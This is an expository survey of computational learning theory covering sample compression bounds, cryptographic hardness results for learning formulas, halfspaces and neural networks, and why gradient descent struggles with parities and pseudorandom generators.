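Boosting came close at about the same time. Each hypothesis in the vote depends on only $O(d)$ training examples, so those examples, with a record of which belong to which round, are enough to rebuild the vote. But the number of rounds grows logarithmically with the sample size $m$, so the scheme keeps $O(d \log m)$ examples.

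Moran and Yehudayoff's *Proper PAC learning is compressing* (2015) removed the dependence on $m$. For any weighting of the sample, some hypothesis built from $O(d)$ examples is right on two thirds of the weight. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a single random mixture of such hypotheses is then right with probability at least 2/3 on every example. However large the sample is, a list of $2^{O(d)}$ hypotheses approximates this mixture to within 1/8 on every example. Since $2/3 - 1/8 > 1/2$, more than half of the list is right on each one. The list is exponentially long because its length depends on the VC dimension of the "dual" class, in which points and functions trade places, and this dimension can be exponential in $d$.

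Several manuscripts have since announced better bounds, but none held up. *Optimally compressing VC classes* (Chase, 2022) announced schemes of size $d$ for every class and was replaced with an empty file the next day. *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme of Size at Most Quadratic in the VC Dimension* (Mansouri and Zilles, 2022) announced a weaker, quadratic bound and was withdrawn after four days.

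In March 2026, Liu and Li also announced a solution. Their retitled April revision, *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, 2026), makes a claim about teaching instead. Its compression method starts from a function's labels on the entire domain, but a sample compression scheme has to work when the sample covers only some of the points and the reconstructor doesn't know which ones.

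### A near-quadratic bound

*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) proved that every class of VC dimension $d$ has a sample compression scheme that uses $O(d^2 \log^2 d)$ examples and $O(d \log^2 d)$ bits of side information. A team of AI agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof without hints, at a cost of about \$344. The agents' first bound grew roughly as $d^{16}$, and they then lowered the exponent in steps.

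The scheme again ends in a vote, but it specifies the voters more compactly. The compressor and reconstructor share a fixed order for all the functions in the class. The compressor keeps some points from the sample, whose labels don't matter at this stage. Functions that label these points the same way form a cell, and the first function in each cell becomes a voter. With $k$ points there are at most $(k+1)^d$ cells, far fewer than $2^k$ when $k$ is large.

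The voters also need weights. The compressor repeatedly finds the example on which the weighted voters do worst and reduces the weight of the voters that get it wrong. It keeps these $O(d \log d)$ labeled examples so the reconstructor can repeat the calculation. The resulting weighted vote fits the whole sample if some mixture of the voters has at most 25% error on every example.

Choosing points that make such a mixture possible is the difficult part, because a bad function may come first in its cell. The compressor starts with all the weight on one function that fits the sample. In each round, it moves as much weight toward the front of each cell as it can within a small error allowance. If the functions at the front then hold at least a quarter of the weight, the compressor stops. Otherwise it adds points that split the cells. Either one last batch of points brings enough weight to the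 front, or a batch of $O(d \log d)$ points raises the entropy of the weight's distribution over the cells by more than 1/128 of a bit. This entropy cannot exceed $d \log(k+1)$, so the process ends after $O(d \log d)$ rounds.

The constants in the proof are very large. For VC dimension $d = 128$, the bound allows more than 500 trillion kept examples, while the majority scheme for a class of $2^{128}$ functions keeps at most 128. The new theorem is useful mainly for classes that are infinite or much larger than $2^d$.

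Cai and colleagues treat the linear bound as open in *Sample compression schemes for balls in structurally sparse graphs* (2026). They recount Floyd and Warmuth's proof that some classes need at least $d$ labeled examples and that every class needs at least $d/5$. Nobody has found a class that needs more than $d$. The link between learning and compression can also fail when an adversary may alter the inputs. *Sample Compression Scheme Reductions* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2025) describes a class that is learnable in that setting but has no compression scheme of bounded size for it.

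The general equivalence between learnability and sample compression is statistical, since it counts the examples kept and doesn't limit running time. In the new scheme, the reconstructor must find the first function in every cell. For a class of pseudorandom functions, this means finding keys that fit given labels, which no efficient algorithm can do once there are enough labels to determine the key.

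## Small functions that no efficient algorithm can learn

No efficient algorithm can learn a pseudorandom function from examples, even though a fixed program and a 128-bit key describe it completely. That program could be fairly complicated, so simpler functions might be easier to learn. Since the 1980s, researchers have looked for the simplest functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Their examples include small logical formulas and neural networks with only two hidden layers.

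### Turning a learner into a test for randomness

Suppose a learner could predict a pseudorandom function with one output bit noticeably better than chance. The following test would then tell the function from a truly random one:

1. Ask for the function's values at random inputs and give them to the learner as labeled examples.
2. Compare the learner's hypothesis with the function on fresh random inputs.
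3. Answer "pseudorandom" if the hypothesis is right clearly more than half the time.

The values of a truly random function at fresh inputs are independent coin flips, so no hypothesis can predict them. If a learner reaches 51% accuracy after a million examples with 128-bit inputs, 100,000 fresh inputs are enough for the test. With a cutoff at 50.5%, it gives a wrong answer less than once in a thousand runs. (A fresh input might repeat a training example, but the probability of this is below $10^{-27}$.)

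Valiant pointed out this reduction in the paper that introduced PAC learning. The reduction also covers learners that choose their own inputs, because an observer of a pseudorandom function may choose inputs too. The test only runs the hypothesis, so the hypothesis can be a formula, a neural network or any other fast program.

### Learners restricted to one form of hypothesis

Other hardness results cover far fewer learners. Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* describes one by Leonard Pitt and Valiant, about rules that are an OR of two conjunctions, such as "features 1 and 2 are present, or features 3 and 4 are". Pitt and Valiant proved that no efficient algorithm can learn these rules with hypotheses of the same form, unless fast randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem.

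A learner can succeed if it is allowed to return an AND of short ORs instead, which for this example is "(1 or 3) and (1 or 4) and (2 or 3) and (2 or 4)". It treats every possible short OR as a new feature and strikes out features as it would for a conjunction. This is fast because 100 features give at most 40,000 such ORs, by a bound in Servedio.

A proof that learning is hard with one form of hypothesis therefore doesn't show that a neural network would fail. Kearns and Valiant wanted hardness results that cover every hypothesis a fast program can evaluate, and that hold for classes of functions much simpler than general circuits.

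### RSA decryption as a small formula

Anyone with a public key can encrypt messages of their choice, and each encrypted message paired with its original is a labeled example of the decryption function. An efficient learner for that function could use such examples to learn to read other people's messages. Yet the function is simple to compute with the private key, so a short, accurate hypothesis exists.

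An RSA public key consists of an exponent $e$ and a number $N$ that is the product of two secret primes. The sender encrypts a message $x$ as $r = x^e \bmod N$, and the key's owner recovers $x$ by computing $r^d \bmod N$ with a private exponent $d$. Kearns and Valiant used the last binary digit of $x$ as the label. An earlier theorem shows that anyone who can guess this digit even slightly better than chance can recover all of $x$.

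Computing $r^d$ takes a long chain of multiplications, which is too much for a small formula. Kearns and Valiant therefore added the repeated squares $r, r^2, r^4, r^8, \ldots$ (all modulo $N$) to each example. An attacker could compute these anyway, so they don't weaken the encryption. The key's owner only has to multiply together the squares whose product is $r^d$.

For example, let $N = 55$, $e = 3$ and $d = 27$. The message 7 becomes $7^3 \bmod 55 = 13$, and the repeated squares begin 13, 4, 16, 36, 31. Since $27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16$, the owner multiplies the first, second, fourth and fifth of these and gets $13 \cdot 4 \cdot 36 \cdot 31 \bmod 55 = 7$. The message is odd, so the label is 1.

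A polynomial-size Boolean formula can carry out this multiplication, and so can a constant-depth threshold circuit, a simple kind of neural network whose gates output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. An earlier reduction by Pitt and Warmuth extends the result to finite automata, which read a string once from left to right with a limited number of internal states. If RSA is secure, no efficient algorithm can predict the functions in any of these classes even slightly better than chance on every input distribution.

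"Small" here means polynomial in the length of the input, which can reach 4.2 million bits per example when $N$ has 2,048 bits.

### Ordinary inputs and learners that ask questions

Encrypted messages with their repeated squares are an unusual kind of data. A PAC learner must succeed on every distribution, so hardness on a single contrived one is enough to rule out PAC learning, but the same functions might be easy to learn on ordinary inputs. Kharitonov's *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning* proved hardness for uniformly random inputs.

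The proof uses a generator that repeatedly squares a number modulo $N$ and outputs the last binary digit of each result. Its output is pseudorandom if factoring $N$ is hard. With some values computed in advance, a small formula can find any bit directly from its position. The hidden function maps each position to its bit, and the learner sees the bits at random positions.

The security proof covers only stretches of polynomial length, but the positions range over an exponentially long sequence, so Kharitonov used functions that repeat a shorter block of bits. Suppose the block has 100 million bits and a learner is right 51% of the time after a million examples, which cover at most 1% of the block. If the bits were coin flips, the learner would be right at most 50.5% of the time, so the extra half a percentage point would distinguish the generator's output from coin flips. A learner with more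 time could memorize the whole block, but the class also contains functions with longer blocks.

Kharitonov extended this to every distribution except those so concentrated that remembering examples beats chance. A known algorithm learns constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates in $n^{\text{polylog}(n)}$ steps, slightly more than polynomial. Kharitonov also showed that this is close to the best possible if factoring takes nearly exponential time.

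These results hold even if the learner can ask for the label of any input it chooses. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, by Angluin and Kharitonov, had shown this earlier for specially constructed distributions. The proof uses encryption schemes that stay secure even when an attacker can have any message decrypted except the one it is trying to read. Asking for a decryption amounts to asking for a label of the decryption function, so these requests don't help a learner with small formulas or shallow threshold circuits.

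Finite automata are different, because Dana Angluin had already found an efficient algorithm that learns them by asking questions. In the hardness proof for automata, every example is one input repeated many times. A learner that asks questions can also submit strings without this form, and the proof gives no way to answer those correctly.

### Intersections of halfspaces

A halfspace is a linear threshold rule, and an intersection of halfspaces labels a point 1 only if all of its halfspaces do. Linear programming can learn a single halfspace. For intersections of two, Tiegel (2026) reports in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* that researchers know of no efficient algorithm for general distributions and have no evidence that none exists.

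Klivans and Sherstov, in *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, proved that intersections of $n^{\varepsilon}$ halfspaces in $n$ dimensions are hard to learn, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$, if approximating the shortest vectors in a lattice is hard in the worst case. This is a weaker assumption than hardness on typical lattices. It is enough because an attack on typical keys of the encryption scheme used in the proof would solve the lattice problem in every case.

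In Oded Regev's scheme, the secret key is a vector $s$ of numbers modulo a prime $p$. The public key is a list of random vectors $a_i$, each paired with a number $b_i$, which is the product $a_i \cdot s$ plus a small random error. To encrypt a 0, the sender adds up a random subset of the pairs $(a_i, b_i)$ to get a pair $(a, b)$. To encrypt a 1, the sender also adds about $p/2$ to $b$. To decrypt, the owner computes $b - a \cdot s$ and checks whether it is closer to 0 or to $p/2$.

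Intersections of halfspaces cannot compute this decryption function on all inputs, because the function contains parity functions. Klivans and Sherstov avoided this problem by choosing an input distribution in which part of the calculation is already done, much as it is for RSA when the inputs include the repeated squares.

Amit Daniely and co-authors used random constraint problems instead. A long enough list of random conditions, each on three variables, almost certainly has no solution, but it seems hard to prove this for a given list. They treated each condition as an input and a hidden solution as the rule that labels it. A learner could predict the labels if a solution existed but not if the labels were random, so its accuracy would distinguish the two cases. According to Tiegel, this rules out efficient learning of slightly more than $\log N$ halfspaces in $N$ dimensions.

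Daniely and Gal Vardi later used local pseudorandom generators, in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits. Each input lists the seed positions that determine one output bit, the label is that bit, and the seed is the hidden rule. The argument works for any number of halfspaces that grows with the dimension, but Tiegel considers the assumption that such generators exist less standard.

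Tiegel's own theorem again relies on lattice problems, assuming that they take exponential time even on a quantum computer. It needs only slightly more than $\log\log N$ halfspaces. For a million dimensions, $\log\log N$ is about 4, but the theorem concerns growth rates and doesn't show that five halfspaces in a million dimensions are hard to learn.

### Networks with two hidden layers

Each unit of a ReLU network computes a weighted sum and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues proved in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) that such networks can be hard to learn when the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution and the labels contain no errors.

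The hidden function comes from a problem called learning with rounding. It multiplies the input by a hidden vector modulo $q$ and rounds the result to a coarser scale. This function takes discrete inputs, so the proof has to carry its difficulty over to Gaussian ones. Daniely and Vardi had found a way to do this for inputs made of bits. The signs of Gaussian coordinates are random bits, but a ReLU network is continuous and can't compute a sign correctly very close to zero. Their network therefore subtracts a large penalty whenever a coordinate is near zero:

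$$F(z) = \text{ReLU}\big(f(\text{sign}(z)) - \text{penalty}(z)\big).$$

Anyone with an ordinary example $(x, y)$ of $f$ can attach random magnitudes to the bits of $x$ to form $z$, then compute the exact label $\text{ReLU}(y - \text{penalty}(z))$ without knowing $f$. A learner for the network would therefore also solve the original problem. This construction needed three hidden layers, and Chen and colleagues reduced that to two.

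Their theorem rules out only learners that reach a squared error below one over some polynomial in the dimension, so a rough approximation might still be feasible. They also proved, without any cryptographic assumption, that statistical-query learners fail. These learners, which include noisy versions of gradient descent, see only approximate averages over the data and never single examples. For somewhat deeper networks, even a learner that can choose its inputs fails under standard assumptions.

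*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proved, under an assumption from lattice cryptography, that networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn when the labels contain a small amount of random noise. Chen and colleagues list the general case without noise as open, though an efficient algorithm exists for learners that choose their inputs.

*Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) shows that, if local pseudorandom generators exist, some shallow networks stay hard to learn after small random changes to their weights. This is evidence that a network can be hard to learn without very finely tuned weights.

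The newest result, *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, November 2026), covers uniformly random inputs on a finite grid, again with two hidden layers and noiseless labels. The hidden function takes random linear measurements of a secret vector modulo a prime $q$, mixes them, divides by $q$ and discards the remainders. In earlier proofs for rounding with a modulus of polynomial size, the modulus had to depend on the number of examples. Qian's functions stay hard to learn from any polynomial number of examples, even for quantum learners, if worst-case problems on general lattices are hard for quantum computers. Exhaustive search could still identify a secret of $N$ numbers from a number of examples proportional to $N$.

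### Transformers and intermediate steps

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can compute cryptographic functions too. *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks* (Domunco, Draguns and colleagues, 2026) writes several hash functions as threshold circuits and converts the circuits into transformer layers. If a class of transformers contains a pseudorandom function with every possible key, the general reduction implies that no training procedure can efficiently learn the whole class.

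Language models often train on text that shows how to reach an answer. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple model of this. A rule takes a string of bits and computes a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits. It appends a 1 if the sum is at least zero and a 0 otherwise, then repeats the process until it has added $T$ bits. The last bit is the answer. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict the answer from inputs and answers alone. If the data include all the intermediate bits, each bit gives a linear inequality for the weights, and linear programming can find weights that fit.

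The problem becomes hard again if the steps come from two sources that always reach the same answers in different ways, with each source covering a different part of the inputs. A learner can fit a rule to each source but may have no efficient way to tell which rule to use on a new input. It can still give two answers, one of which is probably right, and it succeeds fully if it can choose which source to request steps from. Joshi and colleagues note that transformers are not efficiently learnable in the worst case, although next-token prediction from rich and consistent steps seems easy in practice.

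*Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) describes a similar gap for a single attention head, the part of a transformer that computes how much weight each token gets. The head can learn simple Boolean functions if training supplies strong intermediate signals, but learning is infeasible without them. This bound applies to one small architecture, whereas the cryptographic results rule out every efficient learner. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) gives positive results for learners that choose their inputs.

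### Which assumptions still stand

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that such a hardness result is only as strong as its cryptographic assumption and the input distribution it uses. As of December 2026, nobody has refuted any of the assumptions in the table, but a large quantum computer could factor numbers and break RSA. Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits*, proved hardness for quantum learners by assuming that a problem on structured lattices is hard. Their result for shallow threshold circuits requires only that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm solves this problem, so Anthropic's November algorithm, which is slower than polynomial time, doesn't affect it. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't refute the assumptions about random constraints and local generators either.

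| Class | Input distribution | Assumption | Learners excluded | Does the assumption stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits of polynomial size | uniform | one-way functions exist | all efficient learners, even with questions | yes |
| Small formulas, finite automata, shallow threshold circuits | RSA messages with repeated squares | RSA is hard to invert | efficient classical learners | yes, for classical computers |
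| Small formulas, shallow threshold circuits | uniform, and all others that are not too concentrated | factoring is hard | efficient classical learners, even with questions | yes, for classical computers |
| Shallow threshold circuits | uniform | a structured lattice problem is hard for quantum computers | efficient quantum learners, even with questions | yes, for polynomial time |
| Intersections of $n^\varepsilon$ halfspaces | specially constructed | worst-case lattice problems are hard | all efficient learners | yes |
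| Intersections of slightly more than $\log N$ halfspaces | specially constructed | random constraint problems are hard to refute | all efficient learners | yes |
| Intersections of slightly more than $\log\log N$ halfspaces | specially constructed | worst-case lattice problems take exponential time, even for quantum computers | all efficient learners | yes |
| ReLU networks, three hidden layers | Gaussian | local generators exist | all efficient learners | yes, but it is less standard |
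| ReLU networks, two hidden layers | Gaussian | learning with rounding takes well over polynomial time | all efficient learners | yes |
| ReLU networks, two hidden layers | Gaussian | none | statistical-query learners | none needed |
| ReLU networks, one hidden layer, noisy labels | Gaussian | a continuous version of a lattice problem is hard | all efficient learners | yes |
| ReLU networks, two hidden layers | uniform on a grid | worst-case problems on general lattices are hard for quantum computers | all efficient learners, including quantum ones | yes |
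| Repeated linear thresholds, with steps from two sources | specially constructed | lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, or local generators exist | all efficient learners that cannot request steps | yes |

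## What trained networks learn from parities and weak generators

Cryptographic hardness results apply to every efficient learner, but gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, can also fail on functions that another fast algorithm learns easily. The standard example is a parity function, which outputs 1 if the number of ones among a fixed, hidden set of input bits is odd and 0 otherwise. Whether a parity is easy to learn depends on how the learner uses its examples, how much memory it has and whether some of the labels are wrong.

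### Parity with exact labels

Suppose there are three input bits, and the learner has seen 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1 and 111 with label 0. Adding two inputs bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, and adding their labels the same way gives another correctly labeled example. For instance, 110 + 111 = 001, with label 1 + 0 = 1, so the third bit is in the hidden set. Adding 001 to 011 gives 010 with label 0, so the second bit is not in the set. Adding 010 to 110 gives 100 with label 1, so the first bit is in the set.

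Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds a hidden set among $n$ bits from about $n$ random examples in roughly $n^3$ steps. For 100 bits, 110 examples are enough at least 99.9% of the time.

### Why averages and gradients carry almost no signal

A statistical-query learner cannot add examples together, because it only sees approximate averages over the data. This prevents it from learning parities efficiently, because different parities have zero correlation on uniformly random inputs. With labels written as $+1$ or $-1$, let $\chi_S(x)$ be the parity of the bits in the set $S$. For two different sets $S$ and $T$, the product $\chi_S(x)\chi_T(x)$ is the parity of the bits that belong to only one of the sets. That parity is $+1$ on exactly half of all inputs, so $\chi_S$ and $\chi_T$ agree on half of them and disagree on the other half.

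Each query asks for the average of some function $g(x,y)$ of the input and the label, with values between $-1$ and $1$, and gets an answer that may be off by a tolerance $\tau$. Any such function has the form $g_0(x) + y\,g_1(x)$, so its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[g_0(x)] + \mathbb{E}[g_1(x)\,\chi_S(x)].$$

Only the last term depends on the hidden set. Because the parities are uncorrelated, they behave like perpendicular axes, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

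$$\sum_S \mathbb{E}[g_1(x)\,\chi_S(x)]^2 = \mathbb{E}[g_1(x)^2] \le 1.$$

At most $1/\tau^2$ sets can therefore have a term larger than $\tau$. For all the others, $\mathbb{E}[g_0(x)]$ is an acceptable answer, and it gives no information about which of them is the hidden set. With 100 bits and a tolerance of one millionth, each query rules out at most $10^{12}$ of about $10^{30}$ sets, so the learner needs more than $10^{17}$ queries to rule out even half. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2003) cites a general theorem of this kind, which needs no cryptographic assumption and covers any class with more than polynomially many nearly uncorrelated functions.

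The same calculation applies to gradients. Let $p_w(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $w$. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_w(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)] - \mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)].$$

Again only the last term depends on $S$, and for each weight it is a correlation with a parity. Summing over the weights and averaging over the $2^n$ possible sets shows that the variance of the gradient across hidden sets is at most $G^2/2^n$, where $G^2$ bounds the average squared length of $\nabla p_w(x)$ (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017, *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*). For 30 bits, the typical signal is at most about $G/33{,}000$. A batch of $B$ examples estimates the gradient with a sampling error of around $G/\sqrt{B}$, so each step would need about a billion examples for the signal to be as large as the error.

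The bound holds for every architecture. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer wide enough to represent any parity. At around 30 input bits, the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

A sufficiently precise gradient from a single example contains that example, so a network could in principle store examples and learn parities by carrying out Gaussian elimination in its weights. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch, can still learn parities in polynomial time if the batches are small enough and the initial weights are specially designed. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows how this depends on the precision of the gradients. When they are precise enough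 for the batch size, gradient descent can simulate any algorithm that learns from examples, and when they are too coarse, it can do no more than a statistical-query learner. The initial weights in these proofs effectively encode the algorithm being simulated, unlike ordinary random weights.

### Parity with noise

If some labels are wrong, Gaussian elimination fails too, because adding examples also adds up their errors. When a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is flipped at random, the sum of $s$ labels is correct with probability

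$$\frac12 + \frac12(1-2\eta)^s.$$

On 100 bits, elimination typically combines about 50 examples. With 25% noise, the resulting label is better than a coin flip by only $2^{-51}$, and detecting such a small bias would take about $10^{30}$ repetitions. Trying all $2^{100}$ sets and keeping the one that fits best is about as much work, but it needs little data. A label with 25% noise carries up to 0.19 bits of information, so somewhat more than 530 examples are enough to identify the hidden set.

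Blum and colleagues found a faster method, which uses many more examples so that it can add fewer of them together. For 100 bits, we can divide each input into four blocks of 25 bits and collect 134 million examples. The algorithm groups the examples that have the same last block. Within each group, it adds one example to all the others, which sets their last block to zeros. Two more rounds do the same for the third and second blocks. At least 33 million examples remain, each a sum of eight originals with ones only in its first block. There is about a 63% chance that one of them is 1000...0, in which case its label indicates whether the first bit is in the hidden set.

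That label is correct 50.2% of the time, so the algorithm has to repeat the process with new data. Determining one bit with 99.9% confidence takes about $10^{14}$ examples, far fewer than $10^{30}$ but still enormous. In general, the method needs $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ time and examples, slightly less than exponential. It is the best general method known, and *Learning through Internalization* (2026) notes that no tractable algorithm is known for the problem. Oded Regev's encryption scheme relies on a version of this problem that uses numbers modulo a larger prime instead of bits.

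Noise and the restriction to averages are different obstacles. A statistical-query learner tolerates random label noise because the noise only shrinks the averages by a fixed factor. However, Blum and colleagues showed that some functions are learnable from noisy examples but not from statistical queries. One example is a parity whose hidden set lies within the first $O(\log n \log\log n)$ bits. Their method learns it in polynomial time, while every statistical-query learner needs either more than polynomially many queries or answers too precise to estimate from polynomially many examples.

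### Memory and examples

Gaussian elimination must store about $n$ equations of $n$ bits each, or about $n^2$ bits in total. A learner can use barely more than $n$ bits if it tests candidate sets one at a time on fresh examples, but this takes exponentially many examples. Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that any learner with less than $n^2/25$ bits of memory needs exponentially many examples, even when the labels are exact.

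The core of the proof treats each memory state as a list of linear equations that the learner knows about the hidden set. To arrive at a particular long list, the learner must repeatedly receive an example that happens to fit it. Each such event has exponentially small probability and about $n$ of them must occur, so the probability of reaching any given list is around $2^{-cn^2}$ for some constant $c$. A learner with too little memory doesn't have enough states to make up for this. (The harder part of the proof shows that other ways of using the memory don't help much.)

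The bound assumes that the learner reads each example only once. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) describes an earlier result for learners that make two passes over the same data. With much less than $n^{1.5}$ bits of memory, such a learner still needs at least $2^{c\sqrt n}$ examples for some constant $c$. According to *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017), Raz's bound also holds when the hidden set is small. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a similar trade-off for regression on Gaussian data without noise.

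The weak gradient explains ordinary networks' failure on small parities better than a memory limit does. For 30 bits, Raz's threshold is 36 bits of memory, which a few weights exceed, so memory is not the obstacle.

### Progress behind a flat loss curve

The gradient bound is less severe if the hidden set contains only a small number $k of bits, because there are then at most $n^k$ candidates instead of $2^n$. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) found that standard training learns such sparse parities in roughly $n^{O(k)}$ steps, which is close to the limit for statistical-query learners. The loss stays flat for most of training and then drops abruptly.

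Barak and colleagues found that the network makes steady progress toward finding the hidden bits rather than searching blindly. At the start of training, the gradient is slightly larger on weights attached to these bits than on the rest, and repeated updates amplify the difference. The loss hardly changes until these weights are large enough for the network to compute the parity.

We can work out the difference for a single ReLU unit with 51 inputs and initial weights of $+1$ or $-1$. If the hidden set has 4 bits, the average gradient is about 0.0011 in size on each of their weights and 0.00007 on each of the other 47. It takes about 380,000 examples for the larger value to equal the sampling error. With a hidden set of 6 bits, it takes 93 million. In either case, a training run that stops too early would show no progress, although the signal is present from the first step.

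### Written intermediate steps

Parity becomes much easier to learn if the data include the running total. If the hidden bits are 1, 2 and 4, the text after the input would give bit 1, then the parity of bits 1 and 2, then the parity of all three. Each new value depends on only two earlier ones, the previous total and one more input bit. Once the model takes the previous total into account, that input bit correlates perfectly with the next value, so the gradient is strong.

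In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on both versions, with and without the steps. With 100 input bits and a budget of ten million examples, a model with one layer and one attention head failed without the steps once the hidden set had 4 bits. With the steps, it succeeded for every size they tried from 20 to 100, and the number of examples it needed grew about linearly with the size. At each step, the trained model's attention fell almost entirely on the next hidden bit, so a researcher could read the hidden set off the attention pattern.

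Repeating data also helped. For 20 input bits and a hidden set of 6, Wen and colleagues found that most models without intermediate steps reached perfect accuracy after a thousand passes over 10,000 examples, about 1% of all possible inputs. Five passes were enough for models with intermediate steps. A model that learned from 50,000 repeated examples failed to learn from a million. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point to a possible reason. Parities are exactly uncorrelated only over all inputs, so a small sample has chance correlations that weaken the proof that gradients carry no signal.

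Kim and Suzuki used 64-bit inputs and broke the parity into a tree, where each step combines two earlier values. With a hidden set of 32 bits, a model trained only on the final answer saw its loss plateau almost immediately, and adding layers didn't help. A model given the correct intermediate values during training solved the task, but one that had to build on its own intermediate values failed because early errors corrupted the later steps. That model succeeded once a filter blocked each level of the tree until the level below produced useful values.

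The intermediate steps in these experiments are extra labels that reveal the hidden set one or two bits at a time, and someone who already knows the set has to write them. The experiments therefore don't show that a network can find a large hidden set from answers alone.

### Changing the inputs

A different choice of inputs can also create a signal, without any extra labels. Suppose each input bit, written as $+1$ or $-1$, has an average of $\mu$ instead of 0. The covariance between the label and a bit in the hidden set is then

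$$\mu^{k-1}(1-\mu^2),$$

and for every other bit it is zero. If each bit has the same value 90% of the time, $\mu$ is 0.8, and for a hidden set of 10 bits the covariance is about 0.048. A few thousand examples are enough to pick out the hidden bits one at a time. On uniformly random inputs, $\mu$ is 0 and the signal vanishes.

Elisabetta Cornacchia and Elchanan Mossel turned this into a curriculum, a training schedule that moves from easier to harder data. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) recounts their proof that a two-layer network that starts on biased inputs can learn a parity of $k$ bits with polynomial resources. Noisy gradient training on uniform inputs alone needs a number of examples that grows as $n$ to a power proportional to $k$. In *Learning through Internalization*, standard networks also learned parities without staged data,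 from a single mixture of the curriculum's distributions.

A learner that can't choose its inputs may still be able to compute better ones from the examples it receives. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) describes attacks on a lattice problem that turn uniformly random examples into ones with favorable inputs, then train on the new examples. Blum and colleagues' method for noisy parity similarly adds examples together to set whole blocks of input bits to zero.

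### Transformers on linear congruential generators

Parity is hard for gradient descent, although a simple algorithm solves it. Random number generators are a natural next test because many of them have structure that a network might exploit. One example is the linear congruential generator, which follows the rule $x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) \bmod m$.

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers to predict such sequences and tested the models on values of $a$ and $c$ that did not occur in training. The models therefore had to infer the rule from the earlier values in each sequence. With a fixed modulus $m$, two-layer models reached 100% accuracy for moduli up to $2^{32}$. The number of earlier values they needed grew roughly as $m^{1/4}$, so it roughly doubled when the modulus became 16 times as large.

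The models exploit a weakness in the low-order bits. With $m = 16$, $a = 5$ and $c = 3$, the sequence from 1 is

$$1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6.$$

Even and odd numbers alternate, the last two binary digits repeat every four steps, and the last three repeat every eight. After eight numbers, the rest of the sequence is easy to predict, since each number differs by 8 from the one eight steps earlier. For any power-of-two modulus, if $a$ and $c$ give the longest period, the $w$-th lowest bit repeats every $2^w$ steps.

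Tao and colleagues found this method inside a model with one layer and one attention head, trained with $m = 2{,}048$. The strongest direction in its number embeddings, the vectors that represent the input numbers, separates even numbers from odd ones, and the next two group numbers by their remainder when divided by 4. At each position, the attention head attends most strongly to the position that is the largest possible power of two steps back, and the model copies the low bits from there. Weaker links to other positions supply the high bits. When the researchers removed all but the strongest link, the model still copied the low bits correctly but no longer predicted the high ones correctly.

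The task was harder when the modulus also varied and the test modulus was new. It required at least three layers, and the models generalized only to moduli up to $2^{16}$. One attention head estimates the modulus from the largest number so far. On a sequence with modulus 2,048, the researchers replaced this head's output with its output from a sequence with modulus 1,024, and the model then often predicted numbers below 1,024. Other heads specialize in particular prime factors, and disabling the one for 7 destroyed the model's accuracy on base-7 digits.

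The trained models predict the formula's output by a method that needs a longer context than the shortest solution does. If the modulus is a known power of two and the period is as long as possible, three consecutive numbers determine both $a$ and $c$. For example, with modulus 16, the numbers 1, 8 and 11 have differences 7 and 3, so $7a = 3 \pmod{16}$, which gives $a = 5$ and then $c = 3$.

### Permuted generators

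Permuted congruential generators hide these patterns by scrambling the state before they output it. In one small version, the state has 16 bits and the output has 8. The generator takes the exclusive-or of the state's two halves, then rotates the result right by the number in the state's top three bits. For the state 10110010 01101101, the exclusive-or is 11011111. The state's top three bits are 101, or 5, and rotating right by five places gives the output 11111110.

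In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) found that transformers could predict several such generators, again with new values of $a$ and $c$. With 16-bit states, a model trained on one type of generator was nearly perfect after seeing 128 numbers. A model trained on all the types together exceeded 90% accuracy after 512 numbers. By about the 128th number, its middle layers represented the types differently, although the training data did not label them.

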